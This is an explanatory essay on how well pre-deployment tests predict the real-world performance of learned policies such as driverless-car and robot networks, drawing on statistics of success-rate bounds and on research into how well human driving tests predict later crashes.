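# Does a learned policy's test performance predict its performance after deployment?

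## What would it take for a test to predict deployment?

A learned policy is a neural network that chooses actions based on what it observes. Such networks can steer driverless cars, move robot arms, play games or operate a computer for a user. Developers test these policies before deploying them, but no test covers everything a policy will encounter afterwards. People who build, buy or regulate these systems therefore need to know how well test results predict performance after deployment. Schools, employers and licensing authorities have long faced a similar question about people, and have used fairly short examinations to answer it.

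In Great Britain, a learner driver needs to answer 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly and score 44 of 75 points for spotting hazards to pass the theory test, according to the government page *Pass mark and test result*. The practical test involves around 40 minutes of driving. According to the companion page *What happens during the test*, an examiner gives directions along an unpublished route, asks for one reversing exercise and perhaps an emergency stop, and has the candidate follow traffic signs or a sat nav for about 20 minutes. The route never includes a motorway. A candidate who passes may immediately drive unsupervised, including on motorways, at night and in snow.

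Few people would accept a 40-minute driving test as proof that a neural network can drive, even though we accept it for a person. The person and the network would have produced the same evidence, so whatever justifies treating them differently has to come from outside the test.

### Basic terms

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a hilly city with snowy winters. It trains a network on recordings of human drivers in a flat, dry city, then tests the network in a simulator and on a closed track.

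The trained network is the policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. It takes in camera images and the car's speed and outputs steering and braking. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) defines a reactive policy as a mapping from state to action that may involve chance, so the same view of the road may lead to slightly different steering on two occasions.

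The simulator and the track are the test environment, the conditions under which someone assesses the policy. A test environment can also be a set of recorded data or a list of tasks. Deployment means using the policy for its real purpose, here the taxi service, with real consequences.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix in deployment. The shift can come from a new situation, such as snow, or from a change in how often a familiar one occurs. For example, both cities may have cyclists after dark, but the second may have ten times as many.

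Generalisation is how a policy or a person behaves in situations that did not occur in training. One example is how the network behaves when snow first hides the lane markings. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, to mean performance on new cases from the same source as the training cases. A policy can do well in that narrow sense and still fail in the snow.

### Three claims in one

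"The test predicts performance in deployment" can mean that a policy will perform as well in deployment as it did in the test, that candidate policies will rank in the same order, or that rare serious failures will be absent. These claims need different evidence, and a test can support one without supporting the others.

Most people probably have the claim about level in mind, that a policy that completes 90% of its test drives will complete about 90% of its drives in service. Supporting this claim takes enough trials to estimate the success rate precisely, and a reason to think that the trials resemble the service. Many experimenters run too few trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, reports that at a success rate near 50%, ten trials of a task leave a 95% confidence interval of about 30 percentage points either way, and a hundred trials reduce that to about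 10 points. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) notes that robotics researchers commonly run fewer than 50.

A precise estimate can still measure the wrong quantity. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators of language models tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The interval around generalised accuracy is wider because a different selection of questions might have given a different score.

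A buyer choosing between two driving systems, or a developer choosing among twenty saved versions of one network, may only need a test to rank the candidates correctly. A test can do this even when its scores are inaccurate. If a simulator leaves out glare and every candidate loses about 15 points on real roads, the simulated scores are all too high but the ranking is still right. The ranking can change when candidates lose different amounts, for instance because one of them depends heavily on lane markings that glare hides. Evidence that a test ranks candidates correctly therefore has to come from several candidates, each assessed both in the test and in real use. Even then, *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), stresses that agreement between a simulator and reality extends only to the policies, tasks and shifts that the researchers compared.

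Chance also affects rankings more than intuition suggests. Gao and colleagues calculate that an experimenter needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. In a worked example that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) takes from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a gap of 18 points after 20 trials each still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that did worse is actually better. Starting both policies from the same initial positions can help, because some of the luck then affects both in the same way. But even a clear difference on a fixed test may not extend beyond that test. NIST points out that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

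The hardest claim to support is that a policy has no rare, serious failures. An average success rate can hide them. A self-driving taxi that completes 999 of 1,000 trips has an excellent success rate, but the one failure may be a missed exit or a pedestrian's death. Supporting the claim requires either a very large number of trials without a serious failure or another kind of argument, such as one based on a deliberate search for conditions that cause such failures.

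### Random trials from deployment itself

One kind of test requires no knowledge of how the policy works. Evaluators draw situations independently and at random from the conditions of deployment, run the policy in each, and record the outcomes.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states this formally. Let D be the distribution of real environments in which the policy is meant to work, and let M(X, π) be policy π's score in environment X, between 0 and 1. The evaluators want to estimate the mean of M over D. They draw X₁, …, Xₙ independently from D, observe the n scores, and compute an interval that contains the true mean with a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%.

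*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this kind of inference in machine learning. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be sampled independently from the same distribution. And there must be enough of them for the observed average to lie close to the true one. None of these conditions concerns the model's internal workings. Vincent et al. (2024) make the same point about robot policies. Their bounds require no knowledge of the policy, its training data, the robot's hardware or the physics of its surroundings, and do not loosen as the robot's observations become more complex.

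Suppose a policy with an unknown success rate p succeeds in all of 20 random trials. The chance of this is p²⁰, which is about 12% if p is 0.9 and 1.2% if p is 0.8. The chance is exactly 5% when p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861. Any lower success rate would make 20 successes less than 5% likely, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is above about 86%.

The confidence is in the procedure, since at least 95% of evaluators who compute a bound this way will get a true one. For a two-sided interval, which guards against error in both directions, the lower bound drops slightly to 83.2%, as Gao and colleagues note. The textbook margin of error is no use here because it is a multiple of √(S(1 − S)/n), where S is the observed success rate. When S = 1 it is zero, even though 20 trials leave the true rate uncertain.

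The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test has produced no failures. If the failure rate is q, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as simple and very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, who may conclude that an operation is safe because a small series of patients had no complications.

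| Clean trials (n) | Upper bound on failure rate, 95% confidence | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

To show a failure rate below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. If each trial were a 40-minute drive, three million trials would take two million hours, or about 228 years for one car driving nonstop. A fleet of a thousand cars could finish in twelve weeks, but only if nobody changed the software in the meantime, or if someone could argue that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

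The difficulty is older than driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that a well-known calculation of the test miles such cars would need had overlooked two earlier analyses from aerospace. These, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, had reached the same discouraging conclusion almost 25 years earlier.

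Even a perfectly random test can only bound a policy's failure rate, and a policy with a low failure rate can still fail if it is used enough. A policy that fails disastrously once in 10,000 drives, on average, has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test drives without a disaster, but about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 drives in service. The risk is higher in service only because there are more drives, since the distribution of drives is the same as in the test.

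The guarantee also applies only to the conditions in which the trials were run, so a valid bound for one setting may not predict performance in another. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, always with nothing else on the table. With other objects in view, none of them red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, which put its success rate in that setting above 64% at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which lowered the bound to 3.5%.

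The researchers had correctly guessed which of those two settings would hurt performance. In simulation, they took five policies for handling objects and changed the colours of the surroundings or the objects. A lime-green can on a beige floor made one policy perform much worse, as did a tan part for another, while a blue cube made little difference to a third. They could not explain why recolouring an object hurt performance in some tasks but not in others. They recommended running new trials in each new setting, which works for any setting that evaluators can foresee and reach.

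### How real tests depart from random sampling

Hardly any tests of driving systems, robots or language models use independent random samples from deployment. Tests depart from this in several ways, often more than one at a time.

Most commonly, people choose the test cases. A driving examiner asks for a particular reversing exercise, and a developer writes scenarios that seem difficult or important. These choices may be sensible, but the share of chosen cases that a policy passes does not estimate the share it will pass in service. (Evaluators who know how often each kind of case occurs in service can sometimes weight the results to match.) Counting attempts can also hide how few cases people chose. A robot that lifts ten mugs ten times each has made a hundred attempts, but the sample size for a claim about mugs it has never handled is ten. As *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* puts it, the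 count that matters for such a claim is the number of objects.

Simulation allows millions of random trials, but it raises a separate difficulty because they all come from the simulator. Vincent and colleagues (2023) derive guarantees from simulated trials by explicitly assuming that the simulator exactly represents the dynamics the robot will meet. They also show how to weaken the guarantee to allow for a stated amount of mismatch, but someone has to supply that amount. Real trials can help correct a simulator. One method discussed in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reduces the number of physical trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but doesn't reduce it when they are nearly unrelated.

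Conditions also change, sometimes during the test. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a robot experiment that runs into sunset, so the later trials take place in different light from the earlier ones. Over longer periods, the deployment distribution shifts. Cities repaint junctions and new kinds of scooter appear, so trials that were a fair sample of last year's traffic no longer represent current traffic.

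A policy can also change the situations it encounters. A taxi that brakes late arrives at the next junction faster, and closer to the car in front, than the human driver whose recordings supplied the test. Other road users also react to it. The effect is even stronger with a conversational system. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), what a user types next may depend on the model's own replies, the interface and the user's choices, so past conversations alone cannot identify the process that generates future ones. In such cases, an evaluator cannot draw situations from a fixed pool that is the same for every policy. Treating a whole drive or conversation as one trial can restore something like random sampling, but it leaves far fewer trials. Gao and colleagues insist on counting this way, so that a robot episode of a thousand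 steps is one trial.

Finally, developers tune against the test. Suppose a team has 100 saved versions of a network, each with a true success rate of 80%, and runs 20 random trials on each. Any single version has a 1.2% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the 100 gets a perfect score is about 69%. If the team reports only that version's 20 out of 20 and claims with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 86%, the claim is false, even though every trial was random and nobody cheated. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager show that choosing the best of several policies requires a correction. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates, which lowers the bound here from 86% to 68%.

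Developers create a subtler version of the problem when they repeatedly test a policy on the same test and adjust it after each result. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such reuse does not always invalidate the inference from test error to expected error, but it can make the margin of error much wider, so a reliable conclusion needs a larger sample. Running trials only until enough have gone well breaks the guarantee in a similar way.

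### What has to fill the gap

The taxi company's policy succeeded in 20 out of 20 random drives, all without snow. If a tenth of its drives in service will take place in snow, the bound of 86% holds only for the other nine-tenths. The trials guarantee nothing about the snowy drives, since a policy that failed on every one of them would have produced the same 20 successes. Over the whole service, the guaranteed success rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.861, or about 77%. Even that figure depends on knowing the share of snowy drives, which did not come from the trials. To claim a higher rate, the company has to argue that a network that drives well without snow will generalise well enough to drive tolerably in it.

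Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general position as M ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Under random sampling, the assumptions are about how the evaluators gathered the data, which they can largely control. In most other tests, A must also include assumptions about the test-taker. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that a case for using an AI system usually depends on several such inferences, from test items to a capability, from that capability to new tasks, and from those tasks to a particular workplace. Each inference can have good evidence while the overall case fails, because the conclusion of one may not be quite the premise required for the next.

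Examiners rarely state their assumptions about human test-takers because those assumptions are so familiar. Treated as a random sample, one successful 40-minute drive shows with 95% confidence only that a candidate's success rate is above 5%. No licensing authority would license a driver on that basis. The authority relies instead on a belief about how people who can drive for 40 minutes in town behave elsewhere. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that evaluators have carried over such assumptions from testing humans, and that the behaviour of AI models under test does not match them. When the sample is not random, the conclusion depends on a belief about how the test-taker generalises, and an examiner who passes a neural network after the same 40 minutes needs separate grounds for that belief.

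## How well does a driving test predict a person's later driving?

Researchers can check whether someone who drives well for a 40-minute test will drive acceptably elsewhere by linking people's test results to their later crash records. This measures the test's predictive validity, which is how closely its results are associated with the outcome it is meant to forecast. For driving tests, the association is usually weak. People who do badly tend to crash somewhat more often than people who do well, but most people in both groups don't crash in their first year.

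### Test results and later crashes

Licensing centres in Ohio gave young applicants a virtual driving assessment, a simulated drive through situations that commonly lead to serious crashes. In *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash*, Walshe, Elliott and colleagues (2023) used police crash reports to follow 16,914 drivers under 25 who took it. They sorted the drivers into classes by their driving in the simulator. Drivers in the best class, "No Issues", had a crash risk 10% below average (95% confidence interval 6% to 13% below). Drivers in the class "Major Issues with Dangerous Behavior" had a risk 11% above average (1% to 22% above). The differences remained after adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood wealth.

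The worst class therefore crashed about 1.2 times as often as the best. All these drivers had passed the road test on the same day, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Predicting Crash Risk In Young Drivers*. This makes the gap more impressive than it looks, because the simulator found differences among people an examiner had already passed. One of the researchers, Flaura Winston, is an inventor of the assessment and part-owns the company that markets it, according to the press release carried in Medical Xpress' *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing for newly licensed teen drivers* (2023).

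Results on the ordinary road test are also associated with crashes. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied all 136,643 people under 25 who first attempted Ohio's road test in 2018. About 30% failed their first attempt, but 95% of all applicants eventually got a licence. Each additional failed attempt was associated with 8% more crashes in the first year of driving (5% to 12%). The number of errors on the passing attempt was less informative, with a relative risk per error point that rounds to 1.00, although a tiny effect per point could add up over the 25 points that a candidate may lose and still pass.

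Repeated failure seems to be a stronger warning sign. *Attempts at the Practical On-Road Driving Test and the Hazard Perception Test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) used data from the DRIVE study, which followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in their first licensed year in New South Wales, Australia. Drivers who had failed the road test at least four times were 1.79 times as likely to crash as those who passed first time (interval 1.20 to 2.65). Failing the hazard perception test at least twice was associated with a relative crash risk of 1.83 (1.27 to 2.63). The analysis adjusted for social background, behaviour and experience of learning to drive. The intervals are wide, so the effect could be modest or large, and the results apply only to people with several failures.

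A hazard perception test shows candidates video clips of traffic and measures how quickly they respond to a developing danger. Queensland, another Australian state, added a hazard perception test to its licensing process in 2008. *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) compared drivers who failed the test with drivers who passed. Those who failed were 25% more likely (6% to 48%) to have an active crash over the following year, after controlling for age, sex and the amount of driving. An active crash is one in which the driver's vehicle was moving but not parking or reversing. Drivers who failed had also been 17% more likely (6% to 29%) to have an active crash before the test.

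If 4 in 100 drivers who pass have an active crash in a year, a 25% increase means that 5 in 100 who fail do, and the other 95 don't. The pass mark in this analysis also came from a statistical procedure that finds the score that best separates two groups. If the researchers applied the procedure to the same drivers, the 25% probably overstates the difference slightly. However, the review *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety* lists other studies that support the link, connecting slow responses on such tests to past crashes, later crashes and heavy braking on real roads.

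A hazard test that works in one country may not work in another. In *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, Wu, Sun and Gu (2021) warn that tests based on reaction time may fail to separate novices from experienced drivers in developing countries, where drivers meet hazards more often. They built a test for Chinese drivers in which each video clip stops and the driver predicts what will happen next.

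### Why the association is hard to measure

People who fail a driving test are not allowed to drive alone, so researchers usually cannot observe how often they would have crashed. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives this as a main reason there are few careful studies of licensing tests. Studying only people who passed can also make an association between test scores and crashes harder to see, because their scores cover only part of the full range. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

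Suppose 1,000 learners take a test and fall into five equal bands by score, and only the top two bands pass. Suppose also that the chance of crashing in a year of solo driving is three percentage points lower in each band than in the one below.

| Score band (200 learners in each) | Chance of a crash in a year | Crashes if everyone drove | Crashes researchers observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 40 | None: failed |
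| Second | 17% | 34 | None: failed |
| Middle | 14% | 28 | None: failed |
| Fourth | 11% | 22 | 22 |
| Highest | 8% | 16 | 16 |

If everyone drove, researchers could compare 40 crashes in the lowest band with 16 in the highest. Two equally safe groups would differ by that much only about once in 2,000 comparisons. But among the people who actually drive, they can compare only 22 crashes with 16, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. They might well conclude that the test predicts nothing, even though the worst learners would have crashed two and a half times as often as the best if they had all driven.

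Crashes are also rare and partly due to luck, which keeps the correlation low even without range restriction. In the example, the correlation between score band and crashing is about 0.12 when everyone drives, because four-fifths of drivers in the worst band don't crash and some in the best band do. It drops to about 0.05 among those who pass. A low correlation between a driving test and crashes is therefore weak evidence that the test is useless.

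Some of the studies above partly avoid range restriction. Candidates in Queensland already held provisional licences, so Horswill and colleagues could observe crashes among drivers who failed. The researchers in Ohio and New South Wales counted failures before an eventual pass, but this leaves out people who gave up before passing.

British driving examiners record minor faults even when a candidate passes, so researchers can check whether drivers who passed with more faults later have more accidents. Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers to a questionnaire about their first six months on the road. Because these drivers had all passed, none had made a serious or dangerous fault, or more than 15 minor ones. The number of minor faults had no relation to the number of accidents for men and only a weak one for women.

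The explanation seems to lie partly in how much people drove. Candidates with many faults later drove fewer miles and less often in the dark. The researchers fitted a model of the form

accidents = miles^b₁ × exp(b₂/age + b₃ × driving in the dark + b₄ × faults).

Here b₄ measures how accidents vary with faults among drivers of the same age who cover the same distance and drive in the dark equally often. It was statistically significant, and drivers with more faults had more predicted accidents. They appeared to be less safe on a given journey but made up for it by driving less. Baughan and Sexton were unsure whether this higher risk justified failing them. The drivers were not having more accidents in practice, but they could choose to drive more.

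### The same candidate, tested twice

A driving test cannot predict later driving well if it barely predicts the result of the same test a few days later. Baughan and Sexton recruited 366 British learners who had already booked a practical test and gave them a second one within days. Neither the learners nor the second examiner knew the first result. According to *Driving tests*, a report from the Transport Research Laboratory, anyone who passed either test got a licence, so the learners had a reason to try hard both times.

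Only 64% of the people who took the driving test twice got the same result both times. Another 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. Of the 137 people who passed the first test, 57 failed the second. Given the pass rates on the two days, about 52% of results would have matched by chance, so the agreement was not much better than chance. The correlation between the two results was about 0.25.

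Examiners probably did not cause the mismatched results, since two examiners in the same car agree closely on the outcome. Baughan and Sexton think that many learners take the test when they are only just good enough to pass on a good day. In their simplified model, a learner makes serious faults at random around a personal average λ, and one such fault means failure, so the chance of passing is e^(−λ). A learner who averages one serious fault per test passes 37% of the time and gets matching results on two tests 53% of the time. Learners well away from the borderline get matching results much more often, 83% of the time if they average 0.1 serious faults and 96% if they average four.

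Under the model, a borderline learner can also pass by retaking the test. Someone who averages one serious fault per test, and never improves, has an 84% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. A developer who tests enough copies of a mediocre policy gets a perfect score in much the same way. Most learners presumably improve between attempts, since people who fail usually take more lessons, but some of the eventual passes will be due to luck.

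Low reliability weakens any prediction based on the result. The standard formula in test theory is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome),

where reliability means how strongly repeated measurements agree. If the test's reliability is 0.25, its correlation with anything else cannot exceed √0.25, or 0.5. Crash records are unreliable too, because a driver who crashes one year may easily not crash the next. If we suppose that their reliability is 0.1, a true correlation of 0.4 between driving skill and crash risk would show up in the data as only about 0.06.

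A longer test would help, and so would counting less serious but more frequent errors, because both would record more of what each learner does. In 1999, Britain began failing candidates for 16 or more minor faults, after research had found some link between minor errors and a higher risk of accidents. Baughan and Sexton argue that counting these faults could also make the test more reliable, but the limit was so high that fewer than one candidate in 200 failed because of it.

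### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

Even a perfectly reliable test would miss part of what causes crashes. Psychologists distinguish driving skill from driving style. *Why are newly qualified motorists at high crash risk?* (Rowe, Stride and colleagues, 2022) describes skill as control of the car and the ability to anticipate what other road users will do, and style as choices such as speeding or ignoring red lights. An examiner in the passenger seat can judge skill fairly well, but style is harder to judge because candidates who usually speed have good reason not to during the test.

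*Accident liability of novice drivers* (West and Hall, 1998) gives evidence that the test captures only part of the risk. West and Hall questioned 809 British learners and their instructors before the test, then followed those who passed at the first attempt. Skill, confidence and hours of practice predicted passing. A relaxed attitude to breaking traffic rules and a general tendency to break social rules predicted accidents per mile. Low skill ratings from instructors also predicted accidents, so the two sets of predictors overlapped slightly.

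West and Hall combined a learner's attitude to rule-breaking, the learner's expectation of being a safe driver and the instructor's opinion into a single score. The riskiest quarter of new drivers on this score had five times the accident rate of the safest quarter in the first six months. This result is far stronger than any for official tests, but the researchers chose the three measures after seeing which ones predicted accidents in this sample. The gap would probably shrink in a new sample. A licensing authority also could not easily use such a questionnaire, because licence candidates, unlike the learners in the study, would have something to lose by admitting that they liked to speed.

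In Britain, men pass the practical test more often than women, by about five percentage points, but have a higher risk of injury collisions when they start driving, according to *Equality in the driving test* (Smith, Christmas and colleagues, 2025). Men's higher risk may be partly because they drive more. The researchers call for research on how test performance relates to later safety.

Behaviour can also change as soon as the supervisor leaves the car. A US National Institutes of Health study followed the same teenagers from their learner's permits into solo driving. FenderBender's *Teen Crash Risk Highest During First Three Months After License* reports that their crash and near-crash rates were similar to adults' while they were supervised. In their first three months of driving alone, they were four times as likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard. The teenagers probably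 chose some of this change, but they had also lost an adult who watched the road and warned them, which could explain part of it.

Motivation is probably not the only reason new drivers crash. According to *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination*, earlier research attributes most crashes soon after licensing to inexperience, inattention and gaps in skill, not to deliberate risk-taking. Rowe and colleagues surveyed 1,456 new British drivers and found that those who had held a licence for longer, up to six months, reported fewer gaps in skill but a riskier driving style. Crash risk falls steeply over those months, so if the survey is right, improving skill more than makes up for worsening habits. This interpretation is plausible but not firm, because the survey compared different people at different stages and relied on their own reports.

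The test comes just before the most dangerous period of a person's driving. In Ohio, new drivers under 25 had about 15 crashes per 1,000 drivers a month in their first two months, and about 11 a month over the rest of their first year. West and Hall also found substantially fewer accidents per mile in the second six months than in the first.

### How much credit the test deserves

SWOV's review gives little evidence that introducing or improving a driving test visibly lowers the national crash rate, as it should if tests reduced crashes a great deal. The review cites an analysis of ten mostly older studies that found no effect on crashes from adding a theory test. When the United Kingdom introduced its theory test, new drivers' attitudes and behaviour improved somewhat, but their crash risk did not fall. It fell slightly after the country later added a hazard perception test. SWOV also finds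 no marked relation between performance on practical tests and crashes.

British authorities have also tried to make the practical test more like real driving. The Driving Standards Agency (DSA) ran mock tests with 459 learners, and its report *On the road to independence* notes that many learners in a pilot had considered driving without turn-by-turn instructions closer to "real driving" than the existing test. From 2010, the test included ten minutes of such driving. The DSA's successor, the DVSA, doubled this to 20 minutes in December 2017 and added directions from a sat nav, after a trial of the revised test. For its *Driving test changes 2017 impact evaluation*, the DVSA examined whether learners were driving on a greater variety of roads and were better prepared to drive alone.

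Another trial began in May 2025, with more of the test on faster roads, including rural ones. DVSA's *Trialling changes to the driving test* justified the change on the grounds that 48% of those killed or seriously injured in young drivers' collisions were on rural roads, compared with 42% for other drivers. According to an article for instructors on GoRoadie, the DVSA later announced that it would adopt the changes. These are good reasons to think the test now covers more of what matters, but they are not evidence that it prevents crashes. Getting that evidence would take a very large trial. If 14% of new drivers crash in their first year, researchers would need about 9,200 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a test that cut crashes by a tenth.

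The test probably reduces crashes only modestly by keeping riskier drivers off the road. Suppose it identifies a tenth of drivers who crash 25% more often than the rest, as those who failed in Queensland did. That tenth would account for about 12% of crashes. Keeping all of them off the road would lower the average crash rate per driver by only about 2.4%.

According to Baughan and Sexton, the test's main job is to get learners to practise, rather than to filter out bad drivers. The test permanently keeps few people in Britain from driving, since most who fail practise more and try again. The law doesn't require any set amount of training, but learners train because they expect to fail otherwise. The test can encourage this even if it sorts borderline candidates badly, as long as it reliably fails people who take it too early. In the researchers' model, a beginner who averages eight serious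 faults per drive has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing. Comparisons among licensed drivers cannot measure this benefit, because the people who would have driven without enough practice are missing from the data.

Other parts of the licensing system also reduce risk. Many places use graduated licensing, which gives new drivers their full rights in stages, for example by restricting night driving at first. In Ohio, applicants under 18 face such restrictions and must also hold a learner's permit for six months, take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional driving lessons, and practise for 50 hours. Applicants aged 18 or over can skip all of this. People licensed at 16 had 27% fewer crashes in their first two months than those licensed at 18, and 19% fewer over the first year, even though younger drivers would normally be expected to do worse. These figures are adjusted for neighbourhood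 wealth and test performance.

That comparison cannot show which requirement helped. Walshe and colleagues (2022) had no mileage data, so the younger group may simply have driven less, as graduated licensing intends. Hardly anyone over 18 had taken the training, so the study could not separate the effect of lessons from that of age. The same paper describes a randomised trial of driver training in Georgia. A reanalysis of that trial found 13% fewer crashes among trained drivers in the first six months, but the benefit did not last for a year or two. Whether driver training reduces crashes remains an open question, so *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* sets out a new randomised trial in Pennsylvania, although it also states that graduated licensing has reduced deaths.

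Experience after the test may reduce collisions the most. *Evaluation of a new learning to drive syllabus and process*, by Helman, McKenna and colleagues, cites research finding that the average British driver who starts at 17 is 50% less likely to have a collision after one year of driving alone. The differences between passing and failing drivers in Queensland, and between the best and worst classes in Ohio's simulator, are much smaller. Penalties address driving style, which the examiner cannot see. British courts can disqualify drivers, and those guilty of serious offences may have to take a 70-minute test before they drive again. An authority that licenses someone after a 40-minute test relies on that person to keep learning and to care about those penalties, as people generally do.

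## Why does a short test tell us more about a person than about a learned policy?

A 40-minute driving test shows an examiner only a few of the situations that a driver will meet. If the candidate stops for a woman on a crossing, the examiner will assume that the candidate would also stop for a man in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume or someone carrying a mattress. This assumption is safe because people with adequate eyesight recognise other people in almost any clothing or posture, and could do so years before they learned to drive.

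The examiner also assumes much that the test doesn't check. Candidates know without being taught that a child may follow a ball into the road and that water across the road may be deep. They are also in the car and don't want to get hurt, so most of them slow down when they see something they don't understand. We can check whether this is enough by looking at how licensed drivers have fared over an enormous total distance.

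*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the US driving record at about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. The post contrasts this with the best neural networks of the time, which scored about 99.9% on an easy test of reading handwritten digits. The comparison is rough, as alyssavance admits. Commenters objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions before they do harm, and that engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars around human mistakes. So people make far more than one error in 10 billion decisions.

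A licensing authority needs to know how often licensed people kill someone on real roads, and the death rate per mile measures this without a count of decisions. By the rule of three, a new policy would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show from its own record, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A newly licensed person has no such record either, but the authority can rely on the records of other licensed people.

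A new network may have stopped for the woman because it has learned to detect people, or because it has learned to stop when an upright shape appears near white stripes. The examiner sees the same stop in both cases and, unlike with human drivers, has no long experience of such networks to help judge which explanation is more likely.

### What a licence assumes about the driver

A 12-year-old who drives expertly and knows every traffic rule still can't get a licence, because the law also sets a minimum age as a crude stand-in for judgement. An adult can usually tell when something is wrong with the car, pull over safely, improvise when a road is blocked and allow for other people's bad driving. The test measures hardly any of these abilities, so anyone who thinks a network should get a licence for passing it has to explain what would replace the age limit. The nearest equivalent may be evidence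 of how carefully engineers designed and checked the system.

Age is a poor guide to judgement, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. But the licensing authority knows roughly how much more often, and has judged the risk acceptable.

Gavran argues in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test* that we trust a candidate both for passing the exam and for being human. People are predictable enough for an examiner to extrapolate from a short drive, and the law restricts drivers who show signs that they may be less predictable, such as failing eyesight or alcohol use. Gavran applies the same reasoning to software. A few tests may be enough to trust a human programmer's code, because a reviewer knows what mistakes programmers usually make and can check for them. Code from an AI system may contain stranger mistakes, so Gavran would ask for many more tests, or for tests generated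 from a formal model of what the program should do. The argument depends on how strange those mistakes are, but the essay offers no data on this.

People also carry practice over from one condition to another. A year of daylight driving will probably make a novice better at driving at night, which is part of the reasoning behind graduated licensing. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) argue that if a self-driving vehicle lacks the hardware or software for a situation, experience elsewhere won't help. They would still require a licensing test. Under their proposal, a manufacturer confident about everything except night and snow could get a provisional licence that excluded both, then a full one once an updated vehicle had passed an unrestricted test.

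A learned policy's skill can carry over to some new conditions and not others, so "either it has it or it doesn't" is too strong a description. The ice-pouring robot that Vincent and colleagues trained at an empty table still usually succeeded among unfamiliar objects, but it nearly always failed when one of the objects was red. Such transfer is hard to predict in networks. A deployed network also doesn't normally learn from its own drives as a novice driver does, since its behaviour changes only when engineers retrain it.

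### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a pass should change an examiner's mind. Suppose a candidate has learned either the general skill of driving or a narrow substitute that works in conditions like those of the test and fails in many others. All the numbers in this example are invented. A candidate with the general skill passes with probability 0.95. One with the narrow substitute passes with probability 0.90, because the test includes few situations in which the two would drive differently. If g is the examiner's probability, before the test, that the candidate has the general skill, then

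P(general skill | pass) = 0.95g / (0.95g + 0.90(1 − g)).

For a person, long experience with drivers might justify g = 0.98. After a pass, this becomes 0.931/0.949, still about 0.98. For a new network, an examiner with no reason to favour either possibility might start at 0.50. After a pass, this becomes 0.475/0.925, or about 0.51. The test barely changes either figure, so the examiner ends up confident about the person and unsure about the network because they started that way.

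The test is still useful for people, though this argument may seem to imply otherwise, because many learners can't yet drive at all. Suppose that such candidates, whether people or networks, make up half of those who might take the test, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

| What the candidate has learned | Chance of passing | Person: before test | Person: after pass | Network: before test | Network: after pass |
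|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | 0.95 | 49% | 98% | 25% | 51% |
| Narrow substitute | 0.90 | 1% | 2% | 25% | 49% |
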